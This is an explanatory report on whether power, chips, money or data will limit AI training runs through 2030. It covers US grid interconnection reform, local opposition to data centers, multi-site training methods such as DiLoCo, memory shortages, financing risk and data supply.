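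PJM tried again in November, proposing to study data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A year is at least four times as long as FERC wants a data center's study to take. For power plants, though, it would be a large improvement, because those that signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months for them.

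These reforms mainly shorten paperwork, except for interruptible service, which lets a data center start before the missing equipment is in place. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* notes that special electricity rates for large users are spreading as states take a more active role.

### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. Such measures are most likely to appear where opposition is already organized, so the results don't show how voters elsewhere would decide. But in a survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of American adults opposed new data centers in their area.

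Higher electricity bills are a major reason the supply of power to data centers is slow. In a study cited by Arshad, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You at Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30% to 50% of a household's bill, so a 20% increase would add 6% to 10% if utilities passed it on in full. Across four grids, data centers paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth.

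Making data centers pay more of those costs could weaken the opposition, and their operators can probably afford it. The missing $5.1 billion is about half of what a 1 GW site would earn in a year at $2 per GPU-hour. But higher payments won't resolve every objection, because people also worry about water and about competing with technology companies for power.

### How binding is the constraint?

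CSIS considers electricity supply the tightest constraint on US computing. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites by how quickly they can get power, pay extra for rented turbines, and have chips they can't switch on. According to the newsletter ruima, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is better described as short of power than short of GPUs.

Epoch AI agrees that power is a challenge but expects it to delay construction by months, not years. It argues that AI companies can outbid other users for electricity because they spend about ten times as much on chips as on power. Electricity makes up roughly 7% of the cost of renting a GPU, so tripling its price would make computing only about 14% more expensive.

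Outbidding other buyers works better for one company than for the whole industry. If xAI pays more for a turbine, it may only delay someone else's power plant. The total supply of turbines grows only as fast as factories expand, so Epoch AI's case also depends on manufacturers' plans. GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW of gas turbines a year from 2026 and 24 GW a year from 2028. Siemens plans to build 22 GW a year through 2027 and over 30 GW a year from 2028. Together, the two companies' plans total about 246 GW through 2030.

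The United States won't get all of those turbines. It recently accounted for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. At the same shares, it would get roughly 72 GW, of which about 57 GW would count at peak. Epoch AI assumes that US data centers will need 100 GW by 2030, which is near the high end of common estimates. Other manufacturers would add to the total, but many of the turbines will go to other customers. Gas alone therefore falls well short of 100 GW unless AI companies buy much of what the rest of the world has ordered.

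Epoch AI expects solar power and flexible use by data centers to fill the gap. It estimates that solar would contribute about 40 GW after accounting for nights and clouds. Together with gas, these sources could exceed 100 GW even if flexibility provided only a fraction of the 76 GW that Norris and colleagues estimate. Enough power by 2030 is plausible, but it depends on data centers agreeing to cut back at times and on grid operators letting them connect on those terms.

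Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity and lacks only the means to deliver it. It proposes letting the most valuable projects bid for a faster study, because developers can estimate a project's chance of success better than any official scoring system. Bidding would probably help with the queue, but it wouldn't produce more turbines, win local votes or shorten the wait for transformers.

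Events in 2026 give each side some support. Epoch AI's strongest evidence is that the largest sites kept growing. In April, it reported 0.3 GW operating at Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI trains and runs models. By November, the site's computing equipment alone had 0.8 GW. The delays Epoch AI has recorded at the largest sites have also been only months long. Fairwater Wisconsin's expected completion, for example, has slipped by seven to nine months.

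But this comparison favors Epoch AI's view because it covers only sites that some of the world's richest companies have begun to build. It leaves out projects still waiting for permission to connect to the grid, however long their delay.

Forecasts for ordinary projects are worse. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of US data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers hope for. Martucci cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online. Burke's figure is the share of projects expected to be late, while Goldman Sachs's is the share of capacity expected to open. Patrizio (2026) reported in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, that up to half of that year's planned capacity could be late. All three figures are forecasts, and a lack of workers or money can also delay projects.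 In August, Vincent (2026) found in *Reports* that construction was still accelerating.

Warnings of power shortages also continued. Osmonbekov reports that NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, 69% more than it forecast a year earlier. According to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*, state governors wanted PJM to hold an emergency auction for new capacity by September 2026, but PJM planned it for March 2027.

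Gramlich points out that utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably, so the shortages in these warnings would mostly mean longer waits or interruptible connections, not necessarily blackouts. This also makes the forecasts hard to test, because a data center that doesn't get connected never adds to the demand they predicted.

The November votes are the clearest development that Epoch AI didn't anticipate in its essay. A developer can pay more for a turbine, but if it outbids households for electricity, it may lose the local support it needs for a permit. CSIS's claim fits Northern Virginia, where getting power takes longer than construction. For the largest developers, "months, not years" has held so far. Even for them, it is hard to call power the single binding constraint, because chips were also scarce in late 2026.

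### China's different problem

China can add power much faster than the United States. It built 434 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. Even if only 13% of the Chinese total counted at peak demand, the share that the US grid operator PJM allows for solar, that would be 56 GW. Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China* reports that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, says people in the industry there regard energy as a "solved problem".

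Chinese companies are short of advanced chips rather than power. Chips made in China need more electricity for the same work, which uses up part of China's advantage in power. Epoch AI concludes that China would trail the United States in computing even with unlimited electricity, unless it can make or buy more and better chips.

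## Can one training run be spread across many sites?

A developer that can't get several gigawatts at one location could train a model at several smaller sites at once. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes a 10 GW run across 23 sites, which is within the 4 to 16 GW forecast for the largest run of 2030. Google and Meta already train large models in more than one building, although with far less power.

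### How sites share the work

A model trains in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which has one number per parameter showing which way to adjust it. They then adjust all the parameters slightly and start on the next batch.

In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then average their gradients, weighted by how much text each processed, and all make the same adjustment to their copies. Suppose one site processes 60% of a batch and gets a gradient of 0.10 for some parameter, while the other processes 40% and gets 0.20. The combined gradient is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. Dividing the work this way therefore doesn't make the model worse, but the sites may have to wait for one another's gradients.

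How long they wait, compared with how long they compute, depends on two formulas:

computing time per step = 6 × active parameters × tokens per batch / (chip speed × utilization)

exchange time per step = signal delay + 16 × total parameters / bandwidth

The 16 is the number of bits in each entry of the gradient. Larger batches make a run easier to spread across sites, because each step takes longer to compute while the gradient exchange takes the same time. Adding chips makes it harder, because it shortens the computing time. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to spread than other models, because the sites have to exchange gradients for all the parameters even though each token uses only a few of them.

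Chips within a site also divide up the model. In pipeline parallelism, for example, different chips hold different layers, and in tensor parallelism several chips share a single multiplication. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta confines the methods that need the fastest links to one part of a building and uses data parallelism between buildings. Data parallelism tolerates slower links because a site can send the gradients for the model's last layers while still computing those for the earlier ones.

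### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center near each one. A 4,800 km ring of optical fiber would connect them. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
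|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 GW / 196 kW per rack of 72 GPUs | 51,000 racks, 3.7 million GPUs |
| Computing available in 100 days | 51,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second × 30% utilization × 8.64 million seconds | about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Computing needed | 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion | about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Training steps | 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 100 days / 1.8 million | about 5 seconds |
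| Time allowed for the exchange | 5% of 5 seconds | 250 milliseconds |
| Signal delay | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
| Data on each link | 72 trillion × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |

The signal delay leaves 226 milliseconds to send 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits), which requires a bandwidth of at least 5.1 petabits per second. Epoch AI chose 6 petabits per second, so each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, including the delay. Even if the chips were idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

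A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable across the Atlantic, but it is cheap by the standards of AI data centers. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber adds $6,700 per kilometer, which comes to $290 million for the whole ring. Switches add $120 million, for a total of $410 million. That is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion that the buildings would cost, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

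That estimate looks too low, because it doesn't list the transceivers that send and receive the light signals. If each transceiver handles 800 gigabits per second, every link would need about 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. At $10,000 apiece, they would add about $3.5 billion, or 4% of the construction cost, so the network would still be a small part of the budget.

### The assumptions behind the design

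The most important assumption is the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but adding text beyond a critical size hardly improves it. Epoch AI got its figure of 1.1 billion tokens by extending results from Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who found that the critical size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was only 63 million tokens, and Li and colleagues put the critical size for recent models in the tens of millions.

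If the 10 GW run had to use batches of 63 million tokens, each step would take 0.27 seconds. A 0.22-second exchange between sites after every step would stretch the run from 100 days to about 180. A faster network could shorten the exchange, but the signal delay alone would add 9% to the run. Even at a single site, it would be hard to keep 3.7 million GPUs busy with such small batches, so this is partly a limit on very large runs in general.

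The bandwidth needed between sites also depends on the model's design. The model has 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token. If it had only the 4 trillion active ones, the links would need about a third of a petabit per second. Nobody has disclosed training a model close to this size. The largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew of, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 2 trillion parameters.

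The design also depends on dedicated fiber. Sending the gradient once would take 32 hours over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second.

The spare power is the least secure part of the plan. The plant with the most of it, in Maryland, produces just 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks, and the grid would need its power at those hours. Data parallelism makes this easier to manage, since a site that has to cut its power use can take a smaller share of each batch. But Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that these particular plants could supply so much power to data centers, and uses them only as a sign that nearby locations probably could.

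### What companies have done

Google has trained its largest models across several data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google's network was fast enough for ordinary data parallelism between them during Gemini Ultra's training. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that the run used multiple sites, but did not say how many.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its own chips, in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Epoch AI suspects that the chips were in two to four neighboring buildings and drew 20 to 200 MW. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the run's goodput, the share of time in which training made progress, at 93%, compared with 97% for an earlier, smaller Gemini run. The lost time is weak evidence about the effect of distance, because hardware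 failures alone interrupted the run several times an hour.

Meta's training runs are the largest with published details. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several buildings. If the Llama 4 GPUs were H100s, they would draw about 150 MW. The signal delay suggests the buildings were roughly 10 km apart. Li and colleagues write that Meta now wants to train on millions of GPUs and has to consider regions more than 200 km apart because the grid can't supply enough power at one location.

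The longest distance covered in a detailed test is about 1,000 km. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, and kept over 96% of the speed it had reached at a single site. Each data center first combined its own gradients, so only the result crossed the long link. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as Epoch AI's per-kilometer figure implies. If the delay on the 4,800 km ring were also twice as long, the exchange would take 240 milliseconds, still within the target.

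At 1.5 kW per GPU, Nvidia's test would have drawn only about 5 MW. Meta's run was 30 times larger but covered a hundredth of the distance. A 10 GW run over 4,800 km would have to be far larger than Meta's and span a far greater distance than Nvidia's.

Meta's research shows one way distance could cause more trouble than Epoch AI expects. Networks sometimes lose packets, the small pieces in which they send data, and Meta's links between regions lose more than 20 times as many as those inside a building. In a simulated run on 100,000 GPUs, raising the signal delay from 50 to 1,000 microseconds (about 200 km of fiber) made each training step 7% longer on a network that lost no packets. When the network lost one packet in 5,000, the same delay made each step 30% longer, because the standard protocol resends everything that came after the lost packet.

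Epoch AI assumes that a dedicated link would lose about one packet per exchange and resend only that one, which would add a millisecond. Nvidia's result suggests that engineers can keep such losses small if they design the network for it. Data parallelism may also be the wrong choice for such a model. Li and colleagues trained a small mixture-of-experts model 49% faster by placing different layers in different buildings. This was with 128 experts and with the links between buildings at a sixteenth of full capacity.

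Microsoft plans to connect its largest data centers, including Fairwater in Wisconsin, so that they can train models together across regions. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centers. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's cost estimate for the 10 GW ring, though the fiber may well carry other traffic. Still, $10 billion is only about 4% of what the buildings and racks for the 10 GW run would cost. The deals show that Microsoft takes the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it has completed such a run.

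Google advertised the largest capability for multi-site training in April 2026. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that its new network can join 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites, but they don't describe a training run of that size. Google builds such networks because of power constraints. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, point out that moving electricity is much harder than moving data over fiber.

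### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can also manage with slower links if they exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each round has four steps:

1. All sites start with the same parameters and train separately for a while, each on its own text.
2. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved.
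3. The sites average these movements.
4. They apply the average to the starting parameters, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds (called momentum), and begin the next round from there.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and moves to 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. Averaging the two changes gives 0.92, and momentum might carry it on to 0.90. If the sites combine their changes every 24 training steps, they send a 24th as much data as in ordinary data parallelism. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result is no longer the same as training in one place, and researchers have to test whether the model gets worse.

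A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends one at a time while the chips keep computing, which avoids bursts of traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, adds a central program that combines updates from whichever sites are ready, so a broken or slow site doesn't hold up the rest.

Douillard (2026) reports that Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198 in a simulation with eight data centers. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary data parallelism on the same links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

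Model quality has held up so far. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that DiLoCo could do slightly better than data parallelism with less than a hundredth of the communication. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reported worse models from its own version of DiLoCo, which suggests that the details matter.

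All of these tests are small. In one of its largest, Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. If the method worked equally well on Epoch AI's hypothetical model, sending a 24th of the parameters during each five-second step would take about 10 terabits per second, a 600th of what the original design needs. That would remove most of the bandwidth problem, but nobody has shown that a model that large would be as good when trained this way.

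Very large runs may need such methods even at a single site. If every chip failed once a year, one of the 3.7 million GPUs in the 10 GW design would fail every 8.5 seconds, or about once every two training steps. Google simulated 1.2 million chips with this failure rate. Goodput was 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could continue without the broken chips, and 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight separate groups. Google deliberately set the failure rate high, so the real advantage would probably be smaller.

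Low-communication methods also allow training over the public internet on computers owned by many different people. Lidin and colleagues (2026) trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the computing power used in such projects is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to match that of the leading companies before 2030.

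### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems. Each attempt is independent of the others, so a site can generate thousands without contacting other sites, then send back the text and scores. At 8 bytes per token, enough to record the token and its probability, a 10,000-token attempt takes up 80 kilobytes, compared with 144 terabytes for the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model.

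Sites that generate attempts need new copies of the model as it improves, but they can usually keep working with a slightly old one. The chips that train the model on these attempts still have to exchange gradients, so a developer might keep them in one place. If three quarters of the power for a 10 GW run went into generating attempts, the central site would need only 2.5 GW. Generating artificial training text can be spread across sites in the same way. Epoch AI expects such work to make up a large share of future training, but it based its design on ordinary training because that is the hardest kind to spread.

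### Why companies still build large single sites

Epoch AI expects companies to choose one large site whenever they can get the power for it. Long links between sites can fail, and they make it harder to schedule work and save the state of a run. With many sites, a developer also has to deal with permits, rules and labor markets in each place and get permission to lay fiber across state lines.

Flexibility is another reason, because any training method that works across distant sites also works at one site, but the reverse isn't true. A company that builds scattered data centers could be at a disadvantage if a better method needed much more communication.

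These advantages shrink as sites get larger. Utilities are wary of building equipment for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, because several smaller ones would be easier to replace. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus would need more than one of them or its own power plants. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to link sites once they want more than about 10 GW, with each site supplying between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

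Linking could be useful sooner than that. The median run forecast for mid-2028 would use about three quarters of Fairwater Wisconsin's capacity. Two linked sites of that size could each use 38% of their capacity for the run and leave the rest for customers and experiments. A developer with two such sites wouldn't have to delay the run until it had a larger one.

The limit on power at a single location is therefore unlikely to stop training runs from growing, provided that developers lay the fiber in time. But spreading a run across sites doesn't reduce the total power it needs. A 10 GW run still needs 10 GW, a tenth of the 100 GW that Epoch AI assumes all US data centers will need by 2030. Spreading the run lets a developer use spare capacity that is too small for a giant campus. Once that capacity is used up, 23 new sites need as many turbines and solar panels as one site of the same total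 size, and each also needs its own grid connection and local permits.

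## Will power run short before chips, money or data?

A training run needs chips, electricity, money and data, and the one that runs out first, called the binding constraint, limits its size. Suppose a developer can buy enough chips to use 1 GW and can borrow enough for 1.5 GW, but can connect only 0.8 GW of power. It needs more power for a larger run, because extra chips would sit unused. If it then connects another 0.5 GW, chips become the binding constraint, because it has 1.3 GW of power but chips for only 1 GW.

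The binding constraint changes from year to year because supply grows in jumps. A memory factory adds nothing to supply until it is built, then adds a lot at once. A single company can also face a different constraint from the world as a whole. A rich developer can outbid others for scarce chips, which ends its own shortage without adding to the world's supply. Microsoft's chief executive has described his company as short of power rather than GPUs, while Chinese developers are short of GPUs rather than power.

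A calculator on a Stanford course website applies this idea to growth rates. It puts growth at 45% a year for chip production, 35% for networks and 15% for the power available to AI data centers, and takes the lowest figure as the limit. But a supply can grow slowly without limiting AI if there is enough of it to begin with, or if AI can take it from other users, so a useful comparison has to start from amounts. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025, which could not have happened if 15% were the limit.

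### The 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI made such a comparison in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that figure was growing about 4-fold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to 5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ = 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as was used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI asked whether physical limits would prevent a run of that size.

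The study considered power, chip manufacturing, data and the time signals take to travel within a training run. For each, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest run that supply would allow. It gave every uncertain input a low, middle and high value and ran a simulation. The simulation linked inputs that probably move together, such as growth in chip production and in data center power.

The power estimate covers the United States and has three main steps:

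1. Data centers had about 40 GW of capacity. Growing 15% a year, they would reach about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would need 60 GW of that, which leaves 30 GW for AI, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023.
3. The largest developer would have a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW.

Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW of power, after allowing for better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a longer run.

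For data, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. A run on D tokens then has D/20 parameters and takes

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP.

The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run at the target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected images and video to make up the difference.

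The fourth limit exists because a model processes each batch of text one layer at a time, forward and then backward, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Even with fast links, this takes about 120 microseconds per layer. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 14 quadrillion tokens in batches of 60 million, needs 233 million steps. A nine-month run therefore has a tenth of a second for each step, which is enough for about 840 layers, however many chips the developer owns. Such a run takes 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's range also accounts for slower links between servers and for larger batches.

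| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal time | Not a stock | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit and chips as the second. It also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated. The overall estimate is lower than the middle estimate for either chips or power because a run needs both. If chips and power each had an independent 50% chance of allowing some very large run, the chance that both did would be 25%.

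### What has held since 2024

Training compute has kept up with the forecast. The 4-fold trend implied about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, and Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ that July. Developers have not disclosed a larger run since. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Growth of only 3-fold a year from Grok 4's level would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

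Individual sites have also grown as expected. In 2026, the largest passed 1 GW, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2.3 GW of IT power comes to about 3.2 GW with cooling, which would put it in the middle of that range two years early. The efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, faster than the 28% Epoch AI assumed.

The assumption about AI's total power was much too low. Growth from 3 GW to 30 GW implied about 6.5 GW in North America by the end of 2025. The chips sold worldwide by then would need about 30 GW at full power, so North America was well ahead of the forecast even if it hosted only half of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at just over 10 GW, but that probably covers only the chips, since 15 million H100s at 700 watts each would draw 10.5 GW, excluding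 servers and cooling.

Epoch AI's assumption about how much computing one run could use now looks too high. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, not a third, and used about half of its computing for research and training. Even if it stopped all its experiments to make room for one training run, that run would have only 5% to 7.5% of the world's AI computing, compared with the 26% of US capacity that Epoch AI assumed. This error and the one about total power push the estimate in opposite directions.

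Epoch AI also assumed in 2024 that developers could build gas plants in under two years, but new turbine orders now take about five. It worried that climate pledges would limit technology companies' use of gas, but several have bought gas power anyway. Local opposition to data centers has become a more visible political obstacle than those pledges.

### Chips: from packaging to memory

An AI chip combines processor circuits, called logic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM as the main limits on chip output, and each has since been the bottleneck at a different time.

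Advanced packaging ran short first, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the packaging that the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC could supply. TSMC expanded, and the four companies' share of its packaging fell to 80% or 85%, but by then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce. Newer chips use much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In the second half of 2025 the four companies bought nearly all the world's HBM, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers.

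Memory is a harder limit than logic because AI already uses almost all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. HBM has no similar group of buyers to outbid, so getting more of it requires new factories. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck too, as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes.

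The shortages have raised costs but have not stopped growth. The four companies spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter still doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Even so, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

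Epoch AI anticipated this fairly well in its 2024 forecast. It expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year and each new chip to be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, those rates give 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold growth in computing a year.

The next table gives rough projections to the end of 2030 at three growth rates, starting from 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. In the first row, chip shipments grow 2.2-fold in five years, as the International Energy Agency expects, and each chip improves by 44% a year. In the second, data centers get the 290 GW of capacity that the consultancy Gartner (2026) expects them to need in 2030. Uses other than AI stay at their 2025 level of about 75 GW, which leaves 215 GW for AI. Chips also do 40% more computation per watt each year. The last column assumes that one developer can use 5% to 7.5% of the total.

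| Case | Yearly growth in computing | World total, H100 equivalents | Available to one developer's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow chip shipments | 1.7-fold | 300 million | 15 to 22 million |
| Limited by power | 2.1-fold | 580 million | 29 to 44 million |
| Recent chip sales continue | 2.5-fold | 1,470 million | 73 to 110 million |

Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents. The second and third cases would provide enough. The first might, but only if the developer used almost all of its research computing for one run, a large change from current practice.

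Worldwide, power would run short before chips if chip supply grows faster than about 2.1-fold a year. At 1.7-fold, there would be power to spare. At 2.5-fold, AI would need about 545 GW by the end of 2030, nearly twice Gartner's figure for all data centers, so many of the chips would not have power. The threshold is uncertain, and it falls to about 1.9-fold if data centers reach only 200 GW in total. Memory supply limits the number of chips for now, but if memory suppliers catch up after 2027, power is likely to become the tighter limit on the world's AI computing.

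### Money

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI said that a cluster for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it set no upper limit on spending and left open whether anyone would pay. It suggested that a new model earning over $20 billion in its first year would be a sign that investors might. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was $11.6 billion, though that came from several models.

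Actual sites now give a better idea of the cost. Epoch AI estimated the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center at $35 billion when it had about 1.1 GW, which is about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a 6 GW network of sites would cost about $190 billion. A few companies could afford this, especially since they can use the chips for other work after the run.

Paying for the whole industry's growth is harder. Expanding AI from 30 GW to 215 GW would cost about $6 trillion, close to a McKinsey estimate of $5.2 trillion by 2030 cited in the Bank of England's *All chips in!* Expanding it to 545 GW would cost about $16 trillion. Chip sales therefore can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 unless AI earns far more than these forecasts assume, or a gigawatt of computing becomes much cheaper.

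Companies used to pay for most of their data centers out of profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They borrow to make up the difference. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large technology companies' AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morgan Stanley expected private lenders to supply $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that AI infrastructure would cost from 2025 to 2028.

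The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. Trouble at one company can then spread to its suppliers and lenders. The Bank also thinks AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world.

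Higher interest rates alone would do little to slow construction. If the owner of a $35 billion site borrowed the full cost, a rise of two percentage points would add $700 million a year in interest. That is small compared with the site's potential income, since it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which would rent for about $12 billion a year at $2 per GPU-hour. The greater danger is that lenders withdraw because they no longer expect that income, which could happen within weeks. A withdrawal would also affect the other limits, because memory manufacturers and turbine makers are expanding to meet orders that depend on the same loans. The Bank doesn't predict this, and its warning concerns the stability of the financial system rather than the pace of AI.

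### Training data

The data estimate relied on the Chinchilla rule, but developers now train models on far more text per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. Epoch AI's own design for a 10 GW run assumes 500. With r tokens per active parameter, a run on D tokens takes

6 × D²/r FLOP.

At 500 tokens per parameter, the text on the indexed web would be enough for a training run of only 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 4,100 trillion tokens, eight times as much text as the indexed web contains.

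Developers can stretch the supply of data by training on the same text more than once. If a developer discards 80% of the web's text as low quality and trains on the rest ten times, it gets the equivalent of 1,000 trillion tokens, assuming repeated text remains as useful as new text. Images and video might triple that to 3,000 trillion, but estimates of how many text tokens an image is worth range from 2 to 290. It also isn't clear how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning.

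A developer could also build a larger model and train it on less text per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio, 3,000 trillion tokens would support a run of 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over ten times the target. However, the larger model would need more computing for every answer. A shortage of text would therefore make models more expensive to run before it stopped training runs from growing.

Models can write training data too. Suppose the model writing the data was trained with a tenth of the computing used for the new model, which has N parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters, so writing D tokens takes 2 × N/3.2 × D FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning ten times as long would make its output good enough to train the larger model. That raises the total to 6.3 × N × D, almost the same as the 6 × N × D needed for training. Generating the data would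 thus roughly double the computing for the run, so making up for a shortage of text this way would increase demand for chips and power.

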